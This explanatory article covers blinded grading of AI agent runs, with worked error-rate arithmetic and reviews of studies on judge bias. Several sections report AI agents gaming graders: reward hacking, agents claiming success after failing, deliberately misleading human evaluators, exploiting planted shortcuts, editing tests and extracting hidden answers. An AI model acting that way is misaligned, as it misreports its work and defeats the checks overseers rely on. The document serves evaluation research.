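# Blinded grading of AI agent runs and the biases of human and model judges

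## Agent runs, their graders and what blinding means

Blinded grading means judging work without knowing who or what produced it. An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database and reacting to what they return. In blinded grading of agents, the grader marks each attempt at a task as a success or a failure without knowing which version of the agent made it. Developers usually show that training has made an agent more reliable by comparing its success rates before and after. Those rates are calculated from the graders' verdicts, so errors in the verdicts can distort the measured gain.

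In a hypothetical example, a shop's customer-service agent tends to give up, or to carry on as if nothing had gone wrong, when a tool returns an error. Its developers train it to recover from errors. They then run the old and new versions on the same 200 tasks, and a person or an automated grader has to mark the 400 runs. Each version is one arm of the comparison, a term from clinical trials. One task asks the agent to change a customer's address on her account (record 5512) and on her open order (record 8840), and to tell her when both are done. Here is an invented run by the trained version.

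| Step | What the agent did | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched for the customer by email | Account 5512, with one open order, 8840 |
| 2 | Wrote the new address to record 5512 | "Updated" |
| 3 | Wrote the new address to record 8840 | Error: record locked |
| 4 | Waited, then read record 8840 again | Old address, lock released |
| 5 | Wrote the new address to record 5512 | "Updated" |
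| 6 | Read record 5512 | New address |
| 7 | Told the customer that her account and her order both have the new address | (end of run) |

The agent made its mistake in step 5, when it retried with the account's number instead of the order's. The database saved the account a second time, and the order still has the old address. Nothing after step 4 looks like a failure unless the reader compares the record numbers.

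The full record of one attempt is its trajectory: the instructions, the reasoning the agent wrote down, its tool calls, their results and the final answer. "Run" and "transcript" are common names for the same thing. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, collected 1,302 runs by web-browsing agents and had experts label each one. They write a trajectory as a sequence:

T = {o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ}

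Each o is an observation of the web page, each a is an action, and each r is the agent's stated reason for the action. Each new observation results from the previous observation and the action taken on it. The observations come from the environment, while the agent writes the reasons and any closing message, either of which may be false. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* therefore distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

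Even the list of actions in a run's record can be wrong. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examines 2,334 public records of agents on an airline-booking test. The grading code computes the reward by replaying the correct actions through the same function that logs the agent's actions, so both end up in one list. The grader's actions appear in 68% of the records. In 58 records, the agent made no tool calls, but the record shows the complete correct sequence.

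### Four kinds of grader

A rule-based checker is a script that tests the final state or the final answer against fixed conditions. For the address task, it would query the database, find the old address on the order and fail the run, whatever the agent told the customer. Scripts cost little to run and give the same verdict every time, but they test only what their author thought of. In one case from Lù and colleagues, the agent is asked which national park is closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that names Acadia National Park in a full sentence fails because the script accepts only the park's name.

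Human graders read the transcript and, if the study allows it, look at the environment too. The six experts who labelled the runs for Lù and colleagues worked from screenshots, actions and the agent's reasoning, and could open the environment when the screenshots were unclear. Human grading is slow and expensive, so most large studies use people to check other graders rather than to grade every run.

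A model judge is a language model that reads a run and returns a verdict without using tools. Its builders choose what it reads. *APEX-Agents* (2026) gives its judge the task, the agent's output, a log of the changes the agent made and a single criterion, but not the trajectory. The simplified judge of Lù and colleagues gets the actions, the agent's reasoning and the last page. What the judge reads matters a good deal for the address run. A judge that sees only the closing message has no grounds to fail the run. A judge that sees the log of changes can find two writes to the account and none to the order. The full transcript also contains this evidence, but alongside a confident statement that the job is done.

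Such statements do mislead model judges. In one task from an office-software test, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter the user wanted, failed each time, and then wrote in its reasoning that it had succeeded. The judge, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, repeated the claim in its own reasoning and passed the run.

An agent judge is a model judge with tools, able to run code or inspect the environment before giving its verdict. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes plain model judges as passive observers that go by how correct an answer looks, whereas an agent judge can query the state of the system. On the address task, it could look up order 8840, but having the tool doesn't guarantee that it will. Access also varies, since a study may keep the environment running for the judge or keep only the files that the run left behind.

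### What the grader marks

Outcome grading assesses whether the agent completed the task, and process grading assesses how it went about it. A run can do well on one and badly on the other. In step 4 of the address run, the agent met an error, waited and checked again, which is just what the developers trained for. A process grader with "recovers from errors" on its list might mark the run highly, though the order is still wrong. Conversely, *AgentLens* (2026) looks at 1,136 coding runs that had all passed their tests and classes 122 (10.7%) as "Lucky Passes", where a weak process happened to end in a correct patch.

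In its guide, Anthropic advises grading what the agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents often find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee. In some settings, though, the path is what matters. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, had raters judge whole games of Werewolf and told them not to give a high score merely because the agent's side had won, since a team can win through its opponents' blunders. A claim about reliability, however, should rest on outcomes. Training for recovery will very likely produce more visible recovery behaviour, but that is little evidence that a customer's parcel will arrive. Process marks are still useful for explaining a gain, provided the study reports them separately.

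The simplest verdict is pass/fail. Scores allow partial credit, which Anthropic's guide recommends for tasks with several components. The address run could defensibly get half marks, but the order would still go to the old address. In a pairwise choice, the grader picks the better of two runs, so a run can win even when both failed.

*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used all three forms on 1,602 runs of scientific requests by nine models. Three model judges with tools gave each run scores from 0 to 10 and a yes or no on whether the person who asked would be satisfied with no follow-up. The strictest judge gave a yes to 22.2% of the runs and the most lenient to 48.9% of the same runs. A team that graded the old version of an agent with the strict judge and the new version with the lenient one could find a gain of nearly 27 percentage points even if the two versions were identical.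 The ranking of the nine models hardly changed from judge to judge. The paper also compared pairs of scores that the same judge gave to two runs on the same task, which cancels the judge's general strictness but loses information about how good the runs were. Between the two top-ranked models, 39.1% of the pairs were ties, and a tie can mean two good runs or two bad ones.

### Counting a grader's errors

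Testing a grader requires a reference label for each run, which is a verdict treated as true, usually from experts or a trusted checker. Suppose a model judge grades 200 runs, 80 of which actually succeeded.

| | Really succeeded | Really failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 72 | 24 | 96 |
| Judge fails | 8 | 96 | 104 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

The true-pass rate is the share of real successes that the judge passes, here 72 of 80, or 90%. Other fields call it sensitivity or recall. The false-pass rate is the share of real failures that the judge passes, here 24 of 120, or 20%. In medical terms, it is one minus specificity. A grader with a high false-pass rate is lenient. Precision is the share of the judge's passes that are real successes, here 72 of 96, or 75%. The judge reports a success rate of 48%, while the true rate is 40%.

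Precision depends on the agent as well as on the judge. Suppose the same judge, with both error rates unchanged, grades 200 runs from a much better agent, and 160 of them are real successes. It now passes 144 successes and 8 failures, so its precision is 95%, even though the judge has not improved. Precision is therefore a poor basis for comparing a judge's behaviour before and after training, though it is the right measure for someone who wants to collect successful runs to train on.

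Lù and colleagues were mainly interested in precision, the share of a judge's passes that are correct, and found that none of their model judges reached 70% overall. They describe this as 30% of trajectories wrongly marked successful, but the 30% is a share of the runs the judge passed, not of all runs. Their experts passed a little over a quarter of all runs, which implies that the most precise judge, which used GPT-4o, passed roughly 13% of the failed runs. It also passed 83.1% of the successful ones. By the same arithmetic, the official scripts passed only about 4% of the failed runs, but they recognised just 55.9% of the successful ones. The judges were too lenient and the scripts too strict, so neither gave the agents' true success rate.

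A simpler-looking measure is raw agreement, the share of runs on which two graders give the same verdict. It misleads when most runs fall in one class. If an agent succeeds on 10 of 200 tasks, a grader that fails every run without reading it agrees with the experts 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if both graders assigned verdicts at random, each keeping its own share of passes. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The grader that fails everything has pₒ = pₑ = 0.95, so its kappa is 0.

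Or suppose two people each pass 10 of the 200 runs but have only 2 passes in common. They agree on those 2 and on 182 failures, which is 92% of the runs. Chance alone would give 90.5% agreement (0.05² + 0.95²), so kappa is about 0.16. They barely agree on which runs succeeded. If each had passed half of the runs, the same 92% agreement would give a kappa of 0.84.

Published agreement rates also need to be corrected for chance. Lù and colleagues report that two annotators agreed on 89.3% of one agent's runs on WebArena, a set of tasks on replica websites. The experts' success rate for that agent was 42.3%. If the second annotator passed about the same share, kappa is near 0.78, which is respectable. A weaker agent succeeded on only 9.2% of its runs on a harder set of tasks. At that success rate, 89.3% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.36. Kappa measures only agreement, so two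 graders who both believe the agent's closing message will have a high kappa even if the message is false.

### What a grader may be blind to

A grader is blind to a fact if the people running the study have kept that fact from the grader. The practice comes from medicine and experimental science, where assessors who know which treatment a subject received tend to report larger effects. Lang and Stroup (2020), in *Who knew?*, point out that "double-blind" has no standard definition and that authors who use it often fail to say which groups they blinded. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* reports that one survey of trial authors found 15 different working meanings of the term. "Blinded judges" is just as unclear in a paper about AI agents unless the paper says what the judges did not know.

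To hide the model's identity, Brueckner and colleagues replaced folder names with coded identifiers, removed model and vendor names from the text, and withheld the cost per token, which can reveal the vendor. They acknowledge that writing style remained a possible clue.

When both arms of a comparison start from the same model, the grader must not know whether a run comes from before or after training. Hiding the model's name achieves little if a folder is still called "final checkpoint". Zhang and colleagues hid both the model's identity and its training condition from their raters.

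*Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* (Holman, Head and colleagues, 2015) defines working blind as not knowing the treatment and, ideally, not knowing the purpose or expected result of the study either. Even when every label is hidden, a grader who has heard that the new agent recovers better from errors may take the retry in step 5 as a sign of the new agent and give it the benefit of the doubt. For a model judge, one sentence in the prompt about what the researchers hope to find can reveal the hypothesis.

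**Earlier verdicts** include another grader's mark, the checker's result and the reward the run earned in training. A grader who has seen one of them is no longer independent of it, so agreement between the two means little. Sometimes the result can't be hidden. Anyone who reads a whole game of Werewolf learns who won, so Zhang and colleagues had to rely on an instruction instead. Lù and colleagues had their annotators settle disagreements by discussion. That is a sensible way to arrive at a reference label, but an agreement rate is meaningful only if it is calculated from the verdicts people gave before they talked.

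## How training can raise the score without raising success

Hiding the labels stops a grader from favouring one arm, but the grader can still make different mistakes on the two arms. A trained agent may fail as often as before but in ways the grader misses, which can produce a false gain in its score.

### The measured pass rate

Let p be the agent's true success rate, s the grader's true-pass rate and f its false-pass rate. A share p of the runs really succeeded, and the grader passes a fraction s of them. The remaining 1 − p failed, and the grader passes a fraction f of those. The measured pass rate q is the sum:

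q = s·p + f·(1 − p)

The judge in the earlier table had s = 0.90 and f = 0.20, and the agent's true success rate was 0.40. That gives (0.90 × 0.40) + (0.20 × 0.60) = 0.36 + 0.12 = 0.48, the 48% that the judge reported.

Now suppose that s and f are the same for both arms and that training moves true success from p₁ to p₂. Subtracting one pass rate from the other leaves

q₂ − q₁ = (s − f)·(p₂ − p₁)

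For any imperfect grader s − f is below 1, so the measured gain is smaller than the true gain. With the judge above, the factor is 0.70 and a true gain of ten points shows up as seven. If the true gain is zero, so is the measured gain, apart from chance in which runs the study happened to sample. Grading error of this kind can hide progress but can't create it. (If f were larger than s, progress would look like decline, but such a grader would be more likely to pass a failure than a success.)

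Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of the automatic graders used in training, derive an equivalent formula and call s − f by its statistical name, the Youden index. They report that on a set of mathematics problems, one model judge passed 33.6% of the wrong answers and failed 16.2% of the right ones, for a factor of about 0.50. A rule-based checker passed no wrong answers and failed 10.4% of the right ones, for a factor of about 0.90. The factor can be low even when the false-pass rate is low. The official scripts that Lù and colleagues examined rarely passed a failed run but missed so many successes that a true gain of ten points would show up as about five.

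The picture changes if f differs between the arms.

| | True success (p) | s | f | Measured pass rate (q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 0.90 | 0.15 | 45% |
| After training, success unchanged | 40% | 0.90 | 0.30 | 54% |
| After training, success lower | 36% | 0.90 | 0.35 | 54.8% |

If true success stays at 40%, the score after training is 0.36 + 0.18 = 0.54, so the developers see a nine-point gain even though the agent succeeds no more often than before. If true success falls to 36%, the score is 0.324 + 0.224 = 0.548, a gain of almost ten points, even though the agent would complete eight fewer of the shop's 200 tasks.

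With s unchanged, the measured gain splits into a real part and a false part:

q₂ − q₁ = (s − f₁)·(p₂ − p₁) + (f₂ − f₁)·(1 − p₂)

For the agent that got worse, the real part is −3 points and the false part is +12.8. The false part is the rise in f multiplied by the share of runs that fail, so a given rise in f inflates scores most on hard tests. A 15-point rise adds 13.5 points to the score of an agent that fails 90% of its tasks, but only 1.5 points to the score of one that fails 10%.

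A rise in s can also inflate a gain in score by (s₂ − s₁)·p₂. If a script accepts only the bare name of a national park, an agent that already knew the answer can raise its score by learning to give only the name. Gupta and Joshi report that changing only the method used to extract answers can shift scores on one mathematics test by up to 10 points.

### Why the false-pass rate changes

The simplest cause is that the grader knows which arm each run came from and grades the new agent's doubtful runs more leniently. Blinding prevents this, as long as nothing else in the material reveals the arm.

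Training can also change what a failed run looks like, even if nobody trained the agent against this particular grader. The shop's old agent tended to give up after an error and apologize, which made its failures easy to recognize. Suppose the model judge passes 5% of the failed runs in which the agent admits failure and 45% of those in which it claims success. Of the old agent's 120 failures, 30 end in a claim of success, so f is 0.15. The new agent also fails 120 times, but it has learned to keep trying after an error, and 75 of its failures end in a claim of success, so f is 0.30. This increase in f produces the nine-point gain in the table, even though the judge applies the same rule to every run.

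The numbers are invented, but real judges show the same bias. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares agents' honest failures with false successes, in which the agent signals completion although the task isn't done. Across 25 combinations of judge and prompt, the judges rated honest failures as more failure-like than false successes. Graders can also favor longer answers and longer runs, a bias discussed in a later section.

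The remaining cause is training against the grader. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. If the grader wrongly passes a certain kind of failure, that failure gets the same reward as a success, and the model produces more of it. This is usually called reward hacking. When the same grader then measures the result, it counts these failures as successes, which raises the score.

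Gupta and Joshi separate random errors, which don't depend on anything in the response, from systematic errors, which depend on some property of it, such as a format or a keyword. A model can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones. In one experiment they review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a model still climbed from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. However, a different model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong. In another experiment, the grader wrongly accepted any answer that contained a certain keyword. The model's true success rate ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct grader.

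Blinding hides only the source of a run. The confident closing message, the familiar format and the pattern that fools the judge are all part of the run itself, so they have the same effect on a blinded grader. In the shop example, f doubles even though the judge gets no clue about the agent's version.

Testing the judge before training does not help much either. Gupta and Joshi describe a grader, working without reference answers, that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one, so its false-pass rate rose from 0.32 to 0.83. At a true success rate of 40% and with s constant, that difference would add about 31 points to the score. Gupta and Joshi note that nearly all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs, whereas a model's outputs change during training.

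### Human graders who did not know the source

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports a blinded experiment on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward approximates human approval. The researchers trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages from the QuALITY test and argue for its answers. They trained another to write programs for problems from the APPS test. Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training on 250 questions per test, without being told which version had produced each output. Evaluators had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, which they could run on their own test cases.

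According to the paper's summary, the evaluators' false-pass rate rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS. The underlying rates show that these figures are percentage points.

| Setting | False-pass rate before | False-pass rate after | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, reward based on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| QuALITY, reward based on general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
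| APPS | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. Wen and colleagues calculated the false-pass rates only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the rise in those rates can't come from the trained model failing on a different set of questions.

The APPS result is close to what a rise in f alone would produce. If p and s stay fixed and f rises, every additional approval is a mistake, so approval and the evaluators' error rate should rise by the same amount. On APPS, approval rose by 14.3 points and the error rate by 14.4. In the first QuALITY setting, approval rose by 6.0 points and the error rate by 15.6, which implies that the evaluators also rejected more correct answers.

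The evaluators were still careful. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the trained model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests the evaluators wrote. When the researchers instead rewarded true correctness, the model became more accurate, and its errors misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the imperfect reward, not from training itself.

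The evaluators in the final test had not supplied the reward. On APPS, the model earned its reward without human grading, by passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This rule was chosen because people in a pilot study had checked programs with a handful of simple tests. Using new graders therefore does little if they take the same shortcuts that were built into the reward. The models were small and are now old, and they produced single answers rather than agent runs. But a hurried reader can miss more in a long transcript, so there is little reason to expect people to grade agent runs better.

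### Training on a judge's rubric

Many tasks have no answer that a script can check, so developers write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each task, and let a model judge decide which criteria a response meets. The weighted share of criteria met becomes the reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on medical and scientific questions. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable judges from different companies graded the same responses against the same rubrics but had no part in the training.

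Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share that all three panel judges rejected. Under the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

These shares describe only the new credits, so they are not false-pass rates. The proportion of new credits that were wrong could rise just because the model was running out of real improvements to make. Two other results suggest a worse problem. The weak judge's scores kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained under the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained under the strong judge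 was still improving at the last checkpoint.

The judge made three ordinary kinds of mistake, each accounting for roughly a third of the errors. It credited a criterion with several parts when the response met only some of them, inferred a statement that the response never made, or accepted something on the right topic that missed the precise point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong judge, in nearly the same proportions. A grader of agent runs could easily make the first mistake, for instance by passing the address run because the account was up to date.

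Training with a better judge did not fully solve the problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues asked strong judges to compare responses without a rubric, the judges preferred the original model to the trained one, even where training had used the strong judge. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise. The rubric mostly rewarded answers for including things, so a judge could apply it correctly and still reward a worse answer. Improving s or f in the formula would not fix this, because p was badly defined.

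In such studies, it is hard to tell how much of a rising score is false because nobody knows the true quality of each answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding a bias of their own. One judge scored each response normally, and a second added a bonus whenever the response had a chosen irrelevant feature: certain words, a certain layout, a blessing or self-praise. The researchers trained the model on the sum of the two and tracked the normal score separately. In six of eight combinations of bias and dataset, the combined score kept rising while the normal score stalled or fell.

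Training with the self-praise bonus lowered the model's scores on two benchmarks outside the training setup. On IFBench, which tests instruction following, the original model scored 31.7, the model trained without a bonus scored 33.3, and the model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7. On HealthBench, the corresponding scores were 42.8, 47.4 and 36.1. Developers who looked only at the training judge's score would have seen steady improvement while the model became worse than the original.

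A different judge might not have revealed the problem. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the model that had learned self-praise on the instruction-following data scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 for the original model and 8.5 for the model trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suggest that the habits it learned happened to suit that judge too. Training on the medical data lowered the score, however, so the effect isn't consistent. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading model judges share so many errors that they are worth about two independent votes.

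Reading responses one at a time may not expose the problem either. Wang and colleagues tried two automatic monitors that inspected each training step separately, and both missed the hacking in three of the six training runs. An agent that could compare early and late responses found it in all six. A grader who sees a single agent run without knowing its source is in much the same position as those monitors. The run may look reasonable, and the drift appears only when someone compares many runs from each arm.

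### Which flaws a model finds

All judges have flaws, but training exploits only some of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (*Which Loopholes Get Found?*, 2026) propose that a flaw matters if the model is likely to stumble on it and the judge is likely to reward answers that exploit it. They calculated the "exposure" of each of 14 known patterns of worthless answer by multiplying the share of attempts in which the model produced the pattern by the judge's false-pass rate for that pattern.

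With 256 attempts per training step, a pattern that the model produces once in a thousand attempts and the judge accepts 90% of the time earns about 0.2 rewards per step. A pattern that the model produces in 4% of attempts and the judge accepts 30% of the time earns about 3. The model should learn the second pattern first, although the judge rejects it far more often.

Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using seven judges across 36 main training runs. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of them. The pattern with the highest exposure emerged first in all 12, while the pattern with the judge's highest false-pass rate emerged first in only 6. In four more training runs, the researchers used a rule to block one pattern. Blocking the pattern that had previously emerged first delayed the exploitation by only 10 to 20 steps, after which the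 model switched to a different pattern.

A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the model would exploit it. One judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.979 on the model's ordinary answers, and the model exploited it in all three training runs on hard problems. A related judge scored 0.933, and the model exploited it in one of three. A judge can grade a model's current answers very accurately and still accept a kind of worthless answer that the model rarely produces yet, because such rare answers barely affect the judge's average accuracy.

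Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the original model solved about 17% of the time, and never on easy ones, which it solved about 76% of the time. The training method compares each attempt with others at the same problem. On a hard problem, a worthless answer that the judge accepts may be the only rewarded attempt in its group, which the researchers estimate gives it about 2.6 times as much influence. Developers who train for reliability usually concentrate on tasks the agent fails, where a rise in f also adds most to the score.

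Lyu and colleagues acknowledge a large limitation of the study. The original model produced the patterns only 19 times in 174,760 responses, and without help it did not exploit the judge within 300 steps, so the researchers planted the patterns in an earlier round of training. Their results predict which flaw comes first once the model has some tendency towards it, but provide little evidence about how often this would happen unprompted.

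Training on a judge's reward can also work. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that the final performance of agents that operate phone apps broadly followed the accuracy of the grader that supplied the reward, with a rule-based grader giving the best results. The study's most accurate model judge, at 90.9%, also gave success rates that closely tracked those from human labels across 24 agents. This is good evidence for using such a judge to compare unrelated agents, but weaker evidence for using it to compare an agent before and after training on that judge's reward, because the training may have changed f for the trained agent only.

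Training can also produce real and false gains at the same time. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), which covers agents that act in the physical world, describes a case in which training on a learned reward raised task success by 10.2 points and failures involving the wrong object by 10.9 points. When the reward came from the simulator's record of completed tasks, success rose without a significant increase in those failures.

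### Agents that chase a visible score

An agent that can see its score while it works can exploit a grader without further training. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading agents small machine-learning tasks and asked them to score as high as they could on a public test. Each task contained a planted shortcut that raised the public score but was useless on a hidden test. In one task, the public test shared people or devices with the training data, so an agent could look up values it was supposed to predict. The agents could also do the tasks honestly.

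Two model judges examined the files and both scores for each run, then decided whether the agent had gained its score illegitimately. They found that it had in 57.1% of their decisions, with rates for individual agents ranging from 20.8% to 76.1%. The rates were 82.5% and 72.5% on the two tasks with something real to learn. The rate was 16.3% on the third task, which contained only noise, so the honest result was an accuracy of 50%.

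Instructing the agents not to take such shortcuts lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. In a smaller comparison, requiring agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it did not help. Most agents named or questioned the shortcut somewhere in their records but submitted the result anyway.

The verdicts look sound. Runs that the judges marked as illegitimate did far worse on the hidden test than on the public one, while other runs typically scored nearly the same on both. But the judges had seen the hidden scores, so Prasad and colleagues rightly treat this as a check on consistency, not as independent proof. They also had a third judge, from a company with no agent in the study, repeat the marking, and it gave a rate of 59.5%.

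In BaitBench a script calculated the public score, so neither confident prose nor knowledge of who built the agent could bias it. The score still showed gains that vanished on new data. The study didn't compare agents before and after training, so it can't show that training makes such behaviour more common. It does show that a higher public score from a capable agent is weak evidence of a better solution unless someone has checked the solution on data the agent couldn't see.

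Agents that build their own graders run a similar risk. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes an agent working on simulated robot tasks that had to write its own success checker, which it calibrated on sixteen attempts. The checker marked 699 later attempts as successful and was wrong about 91% of them.

### Judges told to look for exploitation

One way to catch exploitation that judges can miss is to ask them about it directly. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems in a workspace where cheating was easy because the agents could read and edit the test files. It then gave model judges the problem, the final code and a description of the common forms of cheating, and asked them whether the solution was an honest attempt.

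This worked well on problems with clear requirements. A judge built on GPT-5 raised one false alarm and had no known misses, and two other judges made no known errors. (A false alarm is an honest solution wrongly flagged. The paper calls this a "false positive", which is nearly the reverse of a false pass.) Tests hidden from the agents added little, and some solutions passed them with rough heuristics that didn't solve the general problem.

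The result shows that whether a judge notices exploitation depends partly on the instructions in its prompt. But Gabor and colleagues had only 12 confirmed examples with which to test the judges. Their reported rates imply that the two agents whose work they used for this test wrote answers to known test cases into only about four of 290 solutions to the clear problems. They only spot-checked the solutions that no method had flagged, so further misses could have gone unnoticed. They also compare their results with those of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. On METR's more complex tasks, a GPT-5 judge missed 16.7% of the cheating and raised false alarms on 4.6% of honest runs, compared with 1% across all of EvilGenie's problems.

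This approach suits short programs because all the evidence is in the code. The work of customer-service agents is harder to check. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* tested how well five judge models could tell true successes from false ones in runs from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a judge ranks a randomly chosen example of one kind above a randomly chosen example of the other, where 0.5 is chance. No combination of judge and prompt exceeded 0.65, even when the judge had the full specification of the task. On a different set of tasks, giving GPT-4o a checklist of the kinds of action that could not complete the work raised its AUROC from 0.394 to only 0.537.

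Checking for cheating does not solve this problem, as the address run shows. The agent exploited nothing, so a judge looking for cheating could correctly clear the run, and a judge asked whether the task was complete could still pass it. A study that uses both judges should decide before grading starts how to combine their verdicts, including how to score a run that reaches the right result by cheating.

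## Fixing what counts as success and who sets the reference labels

The true success rate, p, depends on how a study defines success. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used a model judge they had designed to score the same runs under two definitions. The agents operated websites by clicking and typing. On one test set, an agent using GPT-5 succeeded on 63.5% of the tasks when the judge assessed how well it had worked, without penalizing it for obstacles beyond its control. The rate was 39.9% when the judge assessed whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

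Developers who define success after seeing the results can choose the definition that makes the new agent look best, perhaps without realising it. They should write down the rules before anyone grades a run from either arm.

### Rules to write before grading

The success condition should describe the end of the run in terms a grader can check. For the address task, it could require that account 5512 and order 8840 both have the new address, that nothing else has changed, and that the closing message is true.

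Many tasks leave more room for disagreement about what counts as success. Rosset and colleagues assume that users care mainly about their primary aim, so a restaurant booking made through OpenTable would be acceptable even if the user had asked for Resy. Some users would object. Either ruling is defensible, but if researchers don't choose one, graders will decide differently.

When one language model wrote the criteria and scored the run in a single step, it tailored the criteria to what the agent had done. Rosset and colleagues therefore had the model write the criteria from the task alone. They also removed "phantom" criteria, which demand things the user never asked for, and criteria that penalised one early mistake several times. They estimate that better criteria account for about half of the improvement in their judge's agreement with people, though they call the evidence anecdotal.

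Someone should also confirm that each task is still possible, because an agent can pass an impossible task only through a grading error. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, an older set of tasks on real websites, and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions.

**Side effects** are unrequested changes, such as buying a warranty along with the product. Lù and colleagues asked their experts about side effects separately from success, while Rosset and colleagues nearly always fail a run that has them. The rule used by Rosset and colleagues suits a claim about reliability better, because the customer has to undo the damage. But model judges are poor at finding side effects. The most precise judge that Lù and colleagues tested was right about only 14% of the runs it flagged. Where the agent works on a database, a script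 that compares the contents before and after the run is safer. The rules should exempt harmless repeats, such as saving the same address to the account twice.

Partial completion counts as failure in a pass/fail study, but graders need a list of the required parts to recognise it. In one run from Lù and colleagues, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent found and reported the cereal but never bought it, and the judge passed the run. Some parts are conditional. If the user asks for organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has no organic ones, the grader must first find out whether the shop had organic blueberries in stock.

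Sometimes the environment blocks the agent with a login page, a CAPTCHA or a sold-out product. Rosset and colleagues give such a run full marks for process if the agent did everything it could, but they still record that the user didn't get what they wanted. A before-and-after study can do the same if both versions of the agent face the same obstacles, which on live websites means running them at about the same time. If the developers exclude a blocked task, they should exclude it for both versions.

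**Timeouts** are runs that hit a limit on time or steps. Suppose the shop's old agent runs out of time on 10 of its 200 tasks and the new one, which retries more often, runs out on 40. Each completes 80 tasks, so both score 40% if timeouts count as failures. But if the developers drop the timeouts, the old agent scores 80 out of 190 (42%) and the new one 80 out of 160 (50%), a false gain of eight points. Real agents also differ in how often they time out. On the test set with the 63.5% and 39.9% scores, 17.0% of runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model, never finished, compared with 7.7% for the GPT-5 agent.

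Whether a lucky success should count depends on the purpose of the grading. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets agents learn from notes on their past attempts. The system treats an attempt as a verified success only if the outcome is right and a judge accepts the reasoning. This rule makes sense for choosing what to learn from, since a lucky attempt can teach a bad habit. To measure performance, however, Song and colleagues score results and average them over eight attempts per task. A reliability study can do the same, because an agent that guesses correctly one time in five will average about a fifth, which is its actual reliability on the task.

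Applied to the address task, the rules might look like this.

| What happened | Verdict | Extra label |
|---|---|---|
| Both records hold the new address, nothing else changed, and the closing message is true | Success | None |
| The account has the new address but the order does not | Failure | Partial completion |
| Both records are right, but the agent also changed the phone number | Failure | Side effect |
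| Both records are right because the agent guessed the order number | Success | Luck |
| The order stayed locked and the agent told the customer so | Failure | Blocked, honest report |
| Both records are right, but time ran out before the agent told the customer | Failure | Timeout |
| Both records are right, but the agent removed the lock, which its instructions forbid | Failure | Cheating |

The extra labels don't change the success rate, but they help explain it. For example, developers will want to know if the new agent has fewer partial completions and more timeouts.

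### Runs that cheat

The rule on cheating can matter more than any other. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

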